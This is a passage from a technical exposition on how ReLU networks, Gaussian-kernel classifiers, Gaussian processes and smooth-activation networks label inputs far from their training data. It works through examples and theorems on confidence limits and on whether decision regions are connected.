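$$\sigma(W_1 tu + b_1) = t\,\sigma\!\left(W_1 u + \frac{b_1}{t}\right)$$

The factor *t* comes out in front, and the bias shrinks to $b_1/t$. The next layer receives *t* times a vector, so the same step applies to it, and so on up to the scores. If $f(x; b)$ denotes the scores of a network with biases *b*, the result is

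$$\frac{f(tu;\, b)}{t} = f\!\left(u;\, \frac{b}{t}\right) \longrightarrow f(u;\, 0) \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

Moving *t* times further out has the same effect on the label as staying in place and dividing every bias by *t*. In the limit, the network gives the same label as it would with all its biases set to zero. Call the scores of this zero-bias network $f_0$. On the last piece of a ray, $f_0(u)$ equals *Vu*, so its entries are the slopes in the confidence formula.

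Hertrich, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved the stronger fact that the outputs of a network and of its zero-bias version differ by at most a constant *C*, which is the same for all inputs. They used this as a step towards a result about depth. The bound starts as the length of the first layer's bias vector. Each later layer multiplies it by the norm of its weight matrix (the most that the matrix can stretch a vector) and adds the length of its own bias vector. The ReLU adds nothing to the bound because it never increases the difference between the two networks.

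This bound gives a distance beyond which the label cannot change. Suppose the highest zero-bias score in direction *u* exceeds the second highest by *g*. At distance *t* this lead is *tg*, and the biases can change it by at most 2*C*, so the label is fixed once *t* exceeds 2*C*/*g*. This distance increases as *g* gets smaller, and if *g* is zero, the bound gives no distance.

In a zero-bias network, multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies all its scores by the same number, so every point on a ray from the origin has the same label. The decision regions are therefore cones, and the distant regions of the original network approach the same cones. The zero-bias network's linear pieces are also cones, and *Toric geometry of ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes how they fit together to form a polyhedral fan. *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations* (2019) shows that this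 scaling property holds at any depth and width. If training starts with all biases at zero, the decision regions are cones at first, even among the training data, and the biases have to change before the network can fit most functions of interest.

Biases affect the final label only where the highest zero-bias scores tie. This normally happens along the edges between cones, which make up a zero fraction of all directions. But if a layer outputs only zeros in some cone, all the zero-bias scores there are zero, and the biases determine the label throughout that cone. The confidence theorem has the same exceptions.

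The limit along a ray does not depend on where the ray starts, because moving the starting point only adds a constant to each number entering the first layer, as a bias does. This is useful when only one input grows, such as time. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem of Hein and colleagues to a ReLU network that predicts a patient's disease class from a brain scan and a time. The theorem covers scaling the whole input. If only the time grows, the input follows a single direction, which could be one of the exceptions, but the confidence still tends to 1 unless the leading zero-bias scores tie in that direction. Time also does extend beyond the training data in practice. In the paper's experiments on synthetic and real data, the predicted probabilities reached their long-range limits within practically relevant horizons, such as a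 few years past the observations given to the model.

### The four points again

A network with two hidden units can classify the four-point example. Let the score be

$$s(x, y) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - 0.75$$

and let a positive score mean blue. The two ReLU terms add up to |*x*|, so the score is 0.75 at both blue points, (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and −0.75 at both red points, (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5). These weights are chosen by hand to keep the arithmetic simple, so they don't show what training would produce.

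Both units have their crease on the vertical axis, so they divide the plane into two pieces, the left and right half-planes. The boundary is one straight line in each piece, at *x* = −0.75 and *x* = 0.75. The red region is the infinite vertical strip between these lines, and the blue region consists of the two separate parts outside it.

The zero-bias score is |*x*|, which is positive in every direction except straight up and straight down, so every other ray eventually stays blue. A ray that moves one unit sideways for every thousand units of height is red up to a height of 750 and blue beyond that. Although the red strip has infinite area, its share of the circumference of a circle around the origin approaches zero as the radius grows. It covers about 4.8% at radius 10 and 0.48% at radius 100.

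With a single score, the confidence in blue is the logistic function $1/(1 + e^{-s})$, which is the softmax of the scores *s* and 0. It is about 0.68 at *x* = 1.5 and about 0.9999 at *x* = 10, although the nearest training point to the latter is at least 8.5 units away. The confidence in red is highest on the vertical axis, where it stays at about 0.68 however far up or down the input moves. The two vertical directions are the exceptions to "almost every ray", and in this example they are the only directions in which a ray from the origin ends in red.

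Under the nearest-neighbour rule, by contrast, the two red wedges cover about a fifth of all directions. At a point 100 units above the training data and 10 units to the side, that rule predicts red, while the network predicts blue with near-certainty.

It would be wrong to conclude that ReLU networks produce strips and nearest neighbours produce wedges. Consider the score

$$3|x| - |y| - 2$$

which takes four hidden units, two for each absolute value. It is positive exactly where the nearest-neighbour rule gives blue, so the two classifiers agree on every input in the plane, apart from ties. The network's confidence in red rises from 92% at the red training points to more than 99.99% at a height of 8. The score |*x*| + |*y*| − 1 also fits the data, but its red region is a closed diamond and every ray ends in blue.

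All three networks are piecewise linear, so any boundary that extends to infinity continues in a straight line, but the weights determine which cones result. *Approximating Positive Homogeneous Functions with Scale Invariant Neural Networks* (2023) shows that zero-bias ReLU networks with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous function whose output scales by the same positive factor as its input. Almost any arrangement of distant labels by direction is therefore possible. Because the training data affect the weights, even a training point deep inside the convex hull can change the distant labels, which it can't do under the nearest-neighbour rule.

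### When the true boundary curves

Suppose the correct label is blue above the parabola *y* = *x*² and red below it, and all the training data have *x* between −3 and 3. Let the network's score be *y* − *g*(*x*), where *g* is a ReLU network that follows the parabola closely within this range. Rocha and colleagues discuss how such a network continues *x*² beyond 3. The parabola's slope at *x* = 3 is 6, so *g* continues roughly along the line 6*x* − 9.

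The boundary then runs along this line while the parabola bends upwards. The vertical gap between them is (*x* − 3)², which is 9 at *x* = 6 and 49 at *x* = 10. The network mislabels inputs in this gap. At (10, 75), the correct label is red because the point is below the parabola, which has a height of 100 there. But the network's score is 75 − 51 = 24, so it predicts blue with a confidence of almost exactly 1.

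Every ray from the origin that isn't exactly vertical eventually falls below the parabola, so the correct label far along it is red. Far from the origin, the network wrongly predicts blue in all upward directions steeper than 6 to 1, a wedge of about 19 degrees, or 5% of all directions, and its confidence there tends to 1. Outside that wedge, it labels distant points correctly even though its boundary is in the wrong place.

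A curved boundary is less of a problem if it closes within the data. Rocha and colleagues trained a network with twelve hidden units to trace a circle of radius 1, and it produced a polygon with twelve corners whose radius was off by up to 0.08. If that polygon were the decision boundary, with red inside and blue outside, only inputs within 0.08 of the circle could get the wrong label. Everything further out would be correctly labelled blue. The parabola causes trouble because it leaves the region covered by the data and continues to bend.

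A classifier can also give the right label with a badly wrong score. Suppose that in the four-point setting the true log-odds of blue (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of red) are *x*² − 0.5625. These are zero at *x* = ±0.75, as is the two-unit network's score. At *x* = 10 the true log-odds are 99.4 and the network's score is 9.25. The error grows without limit as *x* moves away from zero, but every label is still correct. The confidence is almost right too, since both values at *x* = 10 give blue a probability close to 1.

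Failures in predicting numbers don't carry over directly to classification. Xu and colleagues proved that ReLU networks become linear along every direction from the origin, so they can't continue *x*² correctly outside the training data. A classifier, however, only has to give the correct class the highest score. Rocha and colleagues build on this proof, and limit their claim about unbounded errors to networks that output unrestricted numbers and do not normalise their layers.

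### Adding pieces and layers

A larger network has more pieces, which can help it follow a curve more closely inside the training data, but not necessarily beyond it. If a straight piece joins two points on the graph of *x*² that are a horizontal distance *h* apart, its largest error between them is *h*²/4. Reducing the width of the pieces from 1 to 0.1 therefore reduces the largest error from 0.25 to 0.0025.

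Narrower pieces bring only a small improvement outside the data. If the last piece has width *h* and ends at *x* = 3, its slope is 6 − *h*, and continuing it to *x* = 6 gives an error of 9 + 3*h*. The error there is 12 for pieces of width 1 and 9.3 for pieces of width 0.1. Narrower pieces bring the last slope closer to the curve's slope at the edge of the data, but they can't bring the error at *x* = 6 below 9.

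Additional data within the same range have a similar effect. Rocha and colleagues trained networks with twelve hidden units on *x*² between −3 and 3, using from 5 to 150 evenly spaced examples. The number of creases in use rose only from 10 to 12, while the error within the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052. Most of the improvement came from positioning the creases better. Because the data stopped at 3, a crease beyond that point would not have improved the fit.

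Some pieces must be unbounded, however many there are, for the same reason that some decision region must be. In the plane, one hidden layer with *n* units can produce up to 1 + *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pieces. If the creases are in general position (no two parallel and no three through one point), 2*n* of these pieces are unbounded. A hundred units then give 5,051 pieces, and the 200 unbounded ones cover the whole plane outside some circle. Adding units produces more outer pieces, and so potentially more cones, but any boundary within an outer piece still continues straight.

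Adding layers can multiply the pieces much faster without changing the network's behaviour outside the region that contains them. Huchette and colleagues describe a layer of four units that turns the interval from 0 to 1 into a zigzag with four segments. Each further such layer repeats the zigzag within every segment, so ten layers produce 4¹⁰ segments, more than a million, all within that interval. Working through the weights shows that with two or more layers the output is exactly zero for every input below 0 or above 1.

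If the score is this output minus 0.5, the network gives the same label everywhere outside the interval, with 62% confidence at any distance. The outer pieces are constant, so the network doesn't meet the condition in the theorem of Hein and colleagues, and its confidence doesn't tend to 1. The network was deliberately constructed, but it shows that the condition excludes some ReLU networks.

Gaines and Bi proved that the linear pieces of a network with *d* inputs have at most 2*d* neighbours on average, whatever the network's width and depth, under mild assumptions that rule out degenerate weights. In their experiments with networks trained on synthetic data and three benchmark data sets, pieces that contained data tended to have more neighbours than pieces that didn't. This fits the idea that training refines the partition mainly around the data, though the number of neighbours doesn't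 measure how finely the space is divided.

The theorem that sufficiently large networks can approximate any continuous function doesn't remove the limitation either, because it covers only bounded sets of inputs, as Rocha and colleagues point out. Collecting data further out enlarges the bounded set. Training on the parabola up to *x* = 6 instead of 3 would raise the last slope to about 12 and remove the error at 6, but the network would then continue along the line 12*x* − 36, which is wrong by 9 at *x* = 9.

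## Smooth boundaries and how they continue

A ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces, so it continues in straight lines outside the training data. An obvious alternative is a classifier with a smooth boundary. One argument for smoothness is that if scores change gradually, nearby inputs get similar scores, so an input just outside the training data should get the label of the data beside it. Another is that a boundary with few folds probably follows the overall arrangement of the classes, without the extra folds that may fit chance features of the sample.

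Suppose a classifier's label is the sign of a single score *s*(*x*) whose slope never exceeds *L*. The label then can't change within a distance |*s*(*x*)|/*L* of *x*. For example, if the score is 2 and the maximum slope is 4, the label stays the same for half a unit in every direction, whether or not there are data there. This guarantee depends on the score changing gradually, and creases don't weaken it. It therefore also applies to ReLU networks, which have a maximum slope because they have finitely many linear pieces.

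### Smoothness, curvature and length scale

The word "smooth" can refer to three properties. In the strict sense, smoothness is how many times the score function can be differentiated. The slope of a ReLU network's score jumps at every crease, while a sum of Gaussian curves has derivatives of every order. Curvature is how sharply the boundary turns. A circle of radius *r* has curvature 1/*r*, and a straight line has none. The length scale is the distance an input must move before its score changes substantially.

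A classifier can have one of these properties without the others. The score *y* − 0.1 sin(100*x*) has derivatives of every order, but its boundary is a ripple with a radius of curvature of only 0.001 at its peaks. The two-unit ReLU network of the previous section has a score with creases, but its boundaries are straight. The boundaries of trained image classifiers also tend to be flat in most directions near the data, even though many of these networks use ReLU.

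The Gaussian kernel separates smoothness from length scale clearly. It measures the similarity of two inputs as

$$k(x, x') = e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/(2w^2)}$$

where *w* is the width. *Multi-Step Gaussian Process Propagation for Adaptive Path Planning* (2026) notes that choosing this kernel amounts to assuming an infinitely differentiable function, while a separate parameter sets the length scale. The kernel equals 1 when the inputs coincide and, as *Behavioral analysis of support vector machine classifier with Gaussian kernel* (2020) calculates, still equals 0.61 when they are one width apart. At three widths it has fallen to 0.011. Changing *w* from 5 to 0.05 leaves the function just as differentiable, but an example's influence then extends only a hundredth as far.

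### Four bumps and a constant

To classify the four-point example with Gaussian kernels, place a bump of width 0.5 on each training point, counted as positive for blue and negative for red, and add a constant *b*:

$$s(x) = \sum_{p\ \text{blue}} e^{-2\|x-p\|^2} \;-\; \sum_{q\ \text{red}} e^{-2\|x-q\|^2} \;+\; b$$

A positive score means blue. The bumps alone give about 0.99 at the blue points and −1.12 at the red points, so adding any constant between −0.98 and 1.12 still classifies all four points correctly.

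With *b* = 0, multiplying out the squares shows that an input (*x*, *y*) is blue when

$$\cosh(6x) > e^4 \cosh(2y)$$

For large *z*, cosh(*z*) is very close to $e^{|z|}/2$, so away from the centre the condition becomes 6|*x*| > 4 + 2|*y*|, or |*x*| > (|*y*| + 2)/3. This is exactly the nearest-neighbour boundary. The smooth curve differs noticeably from it only near the waist, where both red bumps contribute and push the boundary out from 0.67 to 0.78. At a height of 1, the two boundaries are within 0.003 of each other.

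The labels agree far away because a Gaussian falls off faster the further out it is. If one training point is slightly closer to a distant input than another, its bump there is many times larger, and this ratio keeps growing along a ray. The bumps also become extremely small. At (100, 100) the score is about 10 to the power −17,113, so the label is blue, but the confidence is 50% to thousands of decimal places. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic rounds the bumps to exactly zero once the nearest training point is more than about 19.3 units away, which produces a tie.

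A small constant changes the picture completely:

| Constant *b* | Blue region | Red region | Label at (100, 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | two bounded islands | connected and unbounded | red |
| 0 | two unbounded pieces | connected and unbounded | blue |
| +0.05 | connected and unbounded | one bounded oval | blue |

With *b* = −0.05, each blue island extends from about 0.81 to 2.72 horizontally, and 1.2 units above and below its training point. With *b* = +0.05, blue surrounds an oval red region that reaches 1.72 units up and down and about 0.9 to either side. The constant therefore determines whether the blue region is connected and the label of every distant input. Yet this change in *b* shifts the confidence at the training points by only about two percentage points.

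Beyond a short distance from the data, the constant *b* determines the label. More than 1.36 units from every training point, two bumps of the same colour add up to less than 0.05, the size of *b*, so the label is the sign of *b*. Reducing the size of *b* to 0.000001 only increases this distance to 2.7 units.

### The constant in trained classifiers

The bumps in this example all have the same height, but training normally sets their heights and the constant. A support vector machine, the best-known classifier of this form, sets them to make the margin between the two classes as wide as possible. It gives the bumps at many training points a height of zero, and the remaining points are its support vectors.

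Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016), in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*, proved that the positive region of a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel is bounded if *b* is negative and unbounded if *b* is positive. As in the example, every kernel value tends to zero far from the support vectors, so the sum does too, and only *b* remains. The argument also works for other kernels that decay to zero with distance. If *b* = 0, whether the positive region is bounded depends on the data. For instance, it is bounded when all the positive support vectors lie strictly inside the convex hull of the negative ones.

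In ordinary use, *b* can be positive or negative. Mendes Júnior and colleagues worked on problems such as identifying which of several suspected cameras took a photograph, when the true camera may not be among them. They trained one classifier for each known class against all the others, and added a term to the training objective that makes *b* negative if it is given enough weight. Each known class then occupies a bounded region, and an input that every classifier rejects counts as unknown. The boundedness comes from the extra term, since a standard support vector machine with an equally smooth kernel may produce unbounded regions.

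When the length scale is short, the constant affects predictions even among the training data. *How isotropic kernels perform on simple invariants* (2020) analyses kernels much narrower than the gaps between training points. The nearest example then determines the sign of the sum, but its contribution can be smaller than the constant. In one experiment, the constant had to be removed by hand because it would have kept the test error at 50%. In the four-point example, narrowing the bumps from 0.5 to 0.1 with *b* = −0.05 shrinks the blue region to two discs of radius 0.24.

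Hein and colleagues proved a matching result about confidence, as a contrast to their theorem on ReLU networks. For a network of Gaussian bumps without constants, they give an explicit distance beyond which all *K* labels have a probability within ε of 1/*K*:

$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{\alpha}{\log(1+K\varepsilon)}$$

Here *r* is the distance to the nearest training point, γ is 1/(2*w*²), and α is the largest total difference in bump heights between two labels. In the four-point example with *b* = 0, γ is 2 and α is 4, so the confidence is within one percentage point of 50% at any input more than 1.63 units from the data. The two-unit ReLU network, by comparison, was 99.99% confident at *x* = 10.

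With constants included, the probabilities far from the training data tend to the softmax of those constants, so a smooth classifier has low confidence there only if the constants are close to equal. For example, if we make all four bumps ten times higher and set *b* = 5, the classifier still labels the training points correctly, but it labels everything far away as blue with 99.3% confidence.

### Gaussian processes return to their prior

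Gaussian processes make this default explicit. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs jointly follow a normal distribution. The user chooses a prior mean, which is the expected function before any data, and a kernel, which sets how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. Many common kernels are stationary, meaning they depend only on the displacement between the inputs. For Gaussian and similar kernels, this adds the assumption that nearby inputs have correlated outputs, as *SEEK* (2025) describes.

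After observing values *y* at the training inputs, and with a prior mean of zero, the process has mean and variance

$$\hat m(x) = k_x^\top C^{-1} y, \qquad \hat v(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^\top C^{-1} k_x$$

The vector $k_x$ lists the kernel values between *x* and each training input, and *C* contains the kernel values between the training inputs, plus any observation noise. The tutorial *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025) explains that the data determine the mean between the observations, and that the mean returns to the prior mean away from them. If the kernel decays with distance, $k_x$ tends to zero as *x* moves away from the training inputs, so in the two formulas the mean tends to the prior mean and the variance to the prior variance.

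This happens quickly. With a kernel of width 0.5, a prior variance of 1 and a single noiseless observation of 1, the mean is 0.61 and the variance is 0.63 half a unit from the observation. At one unit, they are 0.14 and 0.98, and at two units the observation has almost no effect. In a classifier that turns such a function into a label, a small positive or negative prior mean has the same effect as *b*.

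*Scalable Gaussian Processes* (2025) points out that when a data set is so large that calculating $C^{-1}$ exactly takes too much computation, an approximation can be poor near the data and still give the correct prior far away. The correction to the prior is a finite sum of weighted kernel values, so it vanishes far from the data whatever the weights are. Distant predictions therefore can't be used to check whether the model learned anything.

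An oblique decision tree divides the input space with a series of tilted flat cuts and ordinarily predicts a constant in each part, or leaf. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, a recent application, also fits a Gaussian process in every leaf. A weight between 0 and 1 shifts the prediction gradually from the constant to the Gaussian process as the input's Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the leaf's training data increases. On a linear function of three inputs, with training inputs between 0 and 1 and test inputs between 1.3 and 2, the new model had a much lower error than the ordinary tree, and its uncertainty estimate rose with distance.

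On 20 standard data sets, the new model had a lower error than the ordinary tree on 14, tied on one and lost on five. This comparison somewhat favours the new model, because each of its results is the better of two kernels' results on the test data. One kernel, which did better than the other on seven data sets, adds a linear part to the Gaussian kernel. The linear part grows with distance rather than decaying, so the model can continue a trend indefinitely instead of returning to its prior mean. All these tests were on predicting numbers, and extending the model to classification remains future work.

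*Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes stationary kernels as poorly suited to extrapolation and instead estimates the prior mean and covariance from earlier observations of the same kind of process. If earlier records all rise and then level off, for example, the model can continue a new record in the same way. The evidence for this default comes from the earlier records, not from smoothness.

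### What smooth activation functions change

Neural networks can also be smooth if their activation functions are. Rocha and colleagues trained three networks, each with one hidden layer of 64 units, to predict *x*² from inputs between −3 and 3, then evaluated them on inputs between −6 and 6. One network used ReLU, one used the S-shaped sigmoid function 1/(1 + $e^{-z}$), and one used GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that is standard in the Transformer networks behind language models. All three fitted *x*² almost exactly within the training range and departed from it immediately outside that range.

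The ReLU network continued at roughly its final slope (see the previous section). The sigmoid network levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although *x*² is 9 at both ends of the training range. Far from the training range, each sigmoid unit tends to 0 or 1, so the output tends to a constant plus the output weights of the units that tend to 1. The plateaus differ because different units tend to 1 on each side. The sigmoid network's output is bounded, but its error against *x*² grows without limit, although Rocha and colleagues describe the error as bounded.

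The GELU multiplies its input *z* by Φ(*z*), the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. For large positive *z* this is almost exactly *z*, and for large negative *z* it is almost 0. One might therefore expect a GELU network to grow on one side and flatten on the other. It grew on both, because a unit with a positive input weight grows to the right and one with a negative input weight grows to the left. The simplest case has one of each:

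$$\mathrm{GELU}(x) + \mathrm{GELU}(-x) = x\,\mathrm{erf}\big(x/\sqrt{2}\big)$$

The error function erf tends to 1 on the right and −1 on the left, so the sum grows like |*x*| in both directions. The trained network had 34 units with positive input weights and 30 with negative ones. The two groups produced final slopes of 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. The network predicted about 1,100 at *x* = 200 and about 1,180 at *x* = −200, but the correct value at both points is 40,000.

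Rocha and colleagues repeated the GELU experiment with 15 networks of 4 to 128 units, and 14 of them diverged on both sides. The exception had only positive input weights, so its output settled to a constant on the left. It also fitted the data worst among networks of its size. Between −6 and 6, the 64-unit GELU network was closer to *x*² than either of the others, because two opposing slopes approximate a parabola fairly well over a short distance.

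The function |*x*| serves as a control because it consists of two straight pieces, which a ReLU network can represent exactly. Rocha and colleagues state that a network trained on an interval containing the corner extrapolates with essentially zero error, though they give no figure. The training data has to include the corner, since a network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth would not produce the other forty-seven, even though a ReLU network could represent them all. ReLU, which has a corner itself, therefore works well when the true function has the same kind of corner, which someone with a general preference for smooth models would not expect.

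These experiments predict numbers from a single input rather than labels, but their results about growth also apply to a classifier's scores. GELU and ReLU differ by at most about 0.17 for any input. If we replace every ReLU in a one-hidden-layer network with a GELU and keep the weights, each score changes by at most about 0.17 times the sum of the absolute output weights. Wherever the leading ReLU score's lead over the others grows without limit, both versions eventually give the same label, with confidence tending to 1. In the two-unit network for the four points, this replacement widens the red strip from |*x*| < 0.75 to |*x*| < 1.06 but keeps its edges straight and vertical.

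Two smooth networks can fit the same boundary well and continue it differently outside the data. For the parabola from the previous section, with blue above it and red below, a GELU network and a sigmoid network both follow the curve well where there are data, and both have derivatives of every order. The GELU network's boundary leaves the data at slopes close to 6, and distant labels are wrong in an upward wedge of about 20 degrees. This is nearly the same as for the ReLU network that followed the curve. The sigmoid network's boundary flattens into horizontal lines at heights of about 20 and 23. Every upward ray therefore ends in blue, and distant labels are wrong in essentially half of all directions.

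### Measuring the size of the boundary

The second idea in favour of smoothness, that simpler boundaries generalise better, needs a measure of simplicity. Burfitt and colleagues measured simplicity by the boundary's size, which they call its volume. For inputs in a plane, this is the boundary's length, and for images with *d* pixel values, it is a (*d* − 1)-dimensional area.

Measuring the size of a decision boundary directly is impractical for images, so researchers measured how much of the input space lies close to the boundary. A formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939 implies that, for small ε, the set of points within ε of a smooth boundary has a volume of about 2ε times the size of the boundary. For a circle of radius 1, this set is a ring of area 4πε, which is exactly 2ε times the circumference.

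To estimate that volume, Burfitt and colleagues drew 100,000 random inputs from a chosen region. They moved each one a distance ε in the direction that most increases the network's training loss, a standard method for constructing misleading images, and checked whether its label changed. The share of inputs whose label changes estimates the share of the region near the boundary. This estimate tends to be too low because the step can miss a boundary that lies within distance ε.

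They applied this to small cubes around the training images, and to cubes around points where the boundary crosses the line between two training images of different classes. The first measurement describes the boundary's size near the data, and the second describes how much it twists between classes. They trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, and fully connected networks, which do not, on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They varied the rate of dropout, which switches off random units during training, from 0 to 0.5, and trained ten networks at each setting.

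For the convolutional networks, the boundary near the training images was smallest at or just before the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. Between the classes, however, the boundary generally grew as dropout increased, even while accuracy improved. Since only one of the two measurements reaches a minimum near the most accurate networks, the detailed results support a weaker claim than the abstract's claim that boundary volume is inversely proportional to accuracy.

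The fully connected networks gave less consistent results. On MNIST, the boundary near the training images was again smallest close to the best dropout rate, but the boundary between classes shrank with dropout under one training algorithm and grew under another. On Fashion MNIST, accuracy was highest when the boundary between classes was largest. On CIFAR-10, accuracy had three noisy peaks, each at a low point in the size of that boundary.

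Dropout changed in every comparison, so it may have affected accuracy and boundary size independently. Boundary size is also only loosely related to smoothness. All of these networks used ReLU, so their boundaries had creases throughout.

The experiments also provide little evidence about inputs outside the data. Burfitt and colleagues tested accuracy on ordinary test images and took both measurements near training images or between them. They also defined a measurement over the whole space of possible images, but left it out of their comparison because it was too noisy. They warn that their method becomes unreliable far from the training data, where the network's gradients can be almost zero.

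### Many smooth continuations

Smoothness helps inside the data, and there are theorems about how much. *Let Time Tell* (2026) uses Gaussian processes to estimate how a series of measurements would have continued if a policy had not changed. With *n* evenly spaced observations before the change, its bound on the error at any point in that period shrinks as $n^{-(s-1/2)}$, where *s* is larger for smoother kernels. With *s* = 2, a hundred times as many observations make the bound a thousand times smaller. The rate depends on new observations filling the gaps between old ones, so it doesn't apply beyond the data, and neither does the error bound for nearest neighbours.

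Even perfect knowledge of a smooth score inside the data does not determine its continuation. Take the four-bump score with *b* = 0 and add

$$h(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \|x\| \le 3 \\ c\,e^{-1/(\|x\|-3)} & \text{if } \|x\| > 3 \end{cases}$$

This function has derivatives of every order, all of which are zero at the edge of the disc. Adding it changes no score within three units of the origin, so measuring smoothness, curvature or accuracy there cannot reveal it. The function tends to *c* far from the origin, and the sign of *c* determines every distant label.

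Gaussian sums and networks with sigmoid or GELU units are analytic functions, unlike *h*. If two analytic functions agree throughout a disc, however small, they agree everywhere, so in principle their values inside the data determine their values outside it. But training provides values at only finitely many points, usually with some error. Two four-bump scores with constants of plus and minus one millionth differ by two millionths at every input, yet they give opposite labels everywhere beyond 2.7 units from the data. Similarly, the sigmoid and GELU networks of Rocha and colleagues agreed closely between −3 and 3, but outside that range the sigmoid network levelled off while the GELU network kept growing.

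A training procedure could instead choose the smoothest function that fits the data, but the result depends on which measure of roughness it minimises. With a single input, minimising the total squared slope gives a function that stays constant beyond the last data point, while minimising the total squared second derivative gives one that continues in a straight line.

Preferring the smallest boundary also determines how the classifier labels inputs far from the training data. In the four-point example, the red oval for *b* = +0.05 has a boundary about 9 units long, while the boundaries of the two blue islands for *b* = −0.05 total about 14 units. Choosing the smaller boundary would make every distant input blue, simply because the red points, unlike the blue points, are close enough together to share one enclosure.

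## Connected and disconnected decision regions

A decision region can be one piece or several, whether or not its boundary is smooth. The design of some narrow networks guarantees that every region is a single piece, whatever the training data. These networks provide the main argument that connectivity matters outside the data. Suppose two clusters of blue training points lie on either side of a red cluster. If such a network fits the data, it must label blue every input along some path between the two blue clusters. That path can't pass through the red training points, so it runs through inputs whose labels the training data don't determine.

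Nguyen and colleagues trace the idea to Makhoul, El-Jaroudi and Schwartz (1989), who studied networks of threshold units, which output 1 if the number they receive is positive and 0 otherwise. Makhoul and colleagues showed that a network with *d* inputs needs at least *d* + 1 units in its first layer to form a disconnected region.

The plane shows why. Each unit draws a line and is on to one side of it. Two crossing lines make four sectors, and a disconnected region would have to consist of two opposite sectors without the other two. The output unit compares a weighted sum of the two signals with a constant. Over either pair of opposite sectors, the weighted sums add up to the same total, so both members of one pair can't exceed the constant while both members of the other pair fall short of it. (Parallel lines are an exception, since the two outer parts can share a label.)

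A third unit removes the restriction. The three units' boundary lines can form a triangle, with each unit on for points outside its own side. No point is outside all three sides, and the points outside any two sides form a wedge beyond the corner where those sides meet. If the network predicts blue when at least two units are on, the blue region consists of these three separate wedges.

### The 2018 theorem

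Nguyen and colleagues proved a similar result for networks with continuous activation functions. Let *d* be the number of inputs and $n_1, \dots, n_{L-1}$ the widths of the hidden layers. The theorem requires

$$d \ge n_1 \ge n_2 \ge \dots \ge n_{L-1}$$

so no hidden layer is wider than the layer before it, and none is wider than the input. The weight matrix of every hidden layer must have full rank, which here means that no unit's weights are a combination of the weights of the other units in its layer. Every activation function must be continuous and strictly increasing, and must take every real value. The leaky ReLU qualifies. The ReLU does not, because it is flat for negative numbers, and neither does the sigmoid, which stays between 0 and 1.

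Under these conditions every decision region is connected. The theorem holds for any number of labels and for any weights that meet the conditions, trained or not.

The proof works backwards from the scores to the inputs. The pre-image of a set under a function is every input that the function maps into that set. A label's decision region is the pre-image, under the hidden layers, of the part of the last hidden layer's output space where that label has the highest score.

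1. Call that part *V*. As the first section showed, it is convex, so it is connected.
2. Undo the activation function. Because σ is strictly increasing and takes every real value, each output comes from exactly one number, and the inverse of σ is continuous. A continuous function turns paths into paths, so the pre-image of *V* under the activation function is connected.
3. Undo the weights and biases. The layer computes *Wh* + *b* from the previous layer's output *h*. Since *W* has full rank and no more rows than columns, the layer can reach every vector *z*, and the vectors *h* that lead to *z* are

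$$W^\top (WW^\top)^{-1}(z-b) + \ker W$$

Here ker *W* is the set of vectors that *W* sends to zero, a flat space through the origin. As *z* moves along a path, so does the first term. Adding a flat space to a connected set leaves it connected, so the result is a connected set in the output space of the previous layer. Steps 2 and 3 are then repeated for each earlier layer until only the inputs remain.

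Steps 2 and 3 work only if the layer can produce every vector in the set. If it can't, one has to discard the unreachable vectors first, and removing part of a connected set can split it.

Networks with one hidden layer need weaker conditions. The outputs of that layer fill a convex box, and *V* is also convex. The intersection of two convex sets is convex, so discarding the unreachable part of *V* can't split it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore need only a continuous, strictly increasing activation function, such as the sigmoid.

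The theorem does not cover the ReLU even in this case, but a small addition to the argument does. Raising a unit's negative input to zero does not change any output. Every point in the region can therefore move, without changing its label, into a convex set where no unit receives a negative input.

### Which conditions matter

Nguyen and colleagues give an example for each condition. The first is a network with layers of 2, 1, 2 and 2 units, counting inputs and outputs, so its width falls to one and then rises again. The single unit in the first hidden layer receives *x* + *y*, and everything after it depends on that one number. The region of the first label is *x* + *y* > 2 or *x* + *y* < −4, which is two half-planes with a strip between them. (The paper prints "and" between the two conditions, but no input satisfies both.)

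The second example has two units in every layer and invertible weights, but uses the ReLU. The region of the first label has two pieces:

$$\{x<1,\ y<1,\ x+y<1\} \quad\text{and}\quad \{y>4,\ y>2x+4\}$$

To the left of the vertical axis, the first hidden unit outputs zero, so the label depends on *y* alone. There, points with *y* below 1 get the first label, points with *y* from 1 to 4 get the second, and points with *y* above 4 get the first again. The whole line *y* = 2.5 gets the second label, and any path between the two pieces of the first label's region must cross it.

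If we keep the weights and replace the ReLU with a leaky ReLU of slope 0.1, the strip to the left of the axis narrows to a point at (−10, 2), and the two pieces join beyond it. With slope 0.01, the strip ends at (−100, 2). The ReLU is the limiting case in which the strip never ends.

Nguyen and colleagues left open whether the theorem holds for deeper networks with functions such as the softplus, log(1 + $e^t$), which is strictly increasing but never negative. It doesn't, and their ReLU example can be adapted to show this. The function log(1 + $e^{\beta t}$)/β differs from the ReLU by at most 0.69/β, and a softplus network can compute it if we rescale the weights and biases. In the ReLU network, the second label's score leads by more than 1 everywhere on the line *y* = 2.5. When β is large, the softplus network's scores are close enough to the ReLU network's that this line still separates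 the two pieces.

Le and Phung (2019), in *When Can Neural Networks Learn Connected Decision Regions?*, claimed that in networks with continuous, invertible activation functions, a label's region is connected exactly when the score vectors that the network can produce with that label scoring highest form a connected set. They also claimed to extend the theory to ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks.

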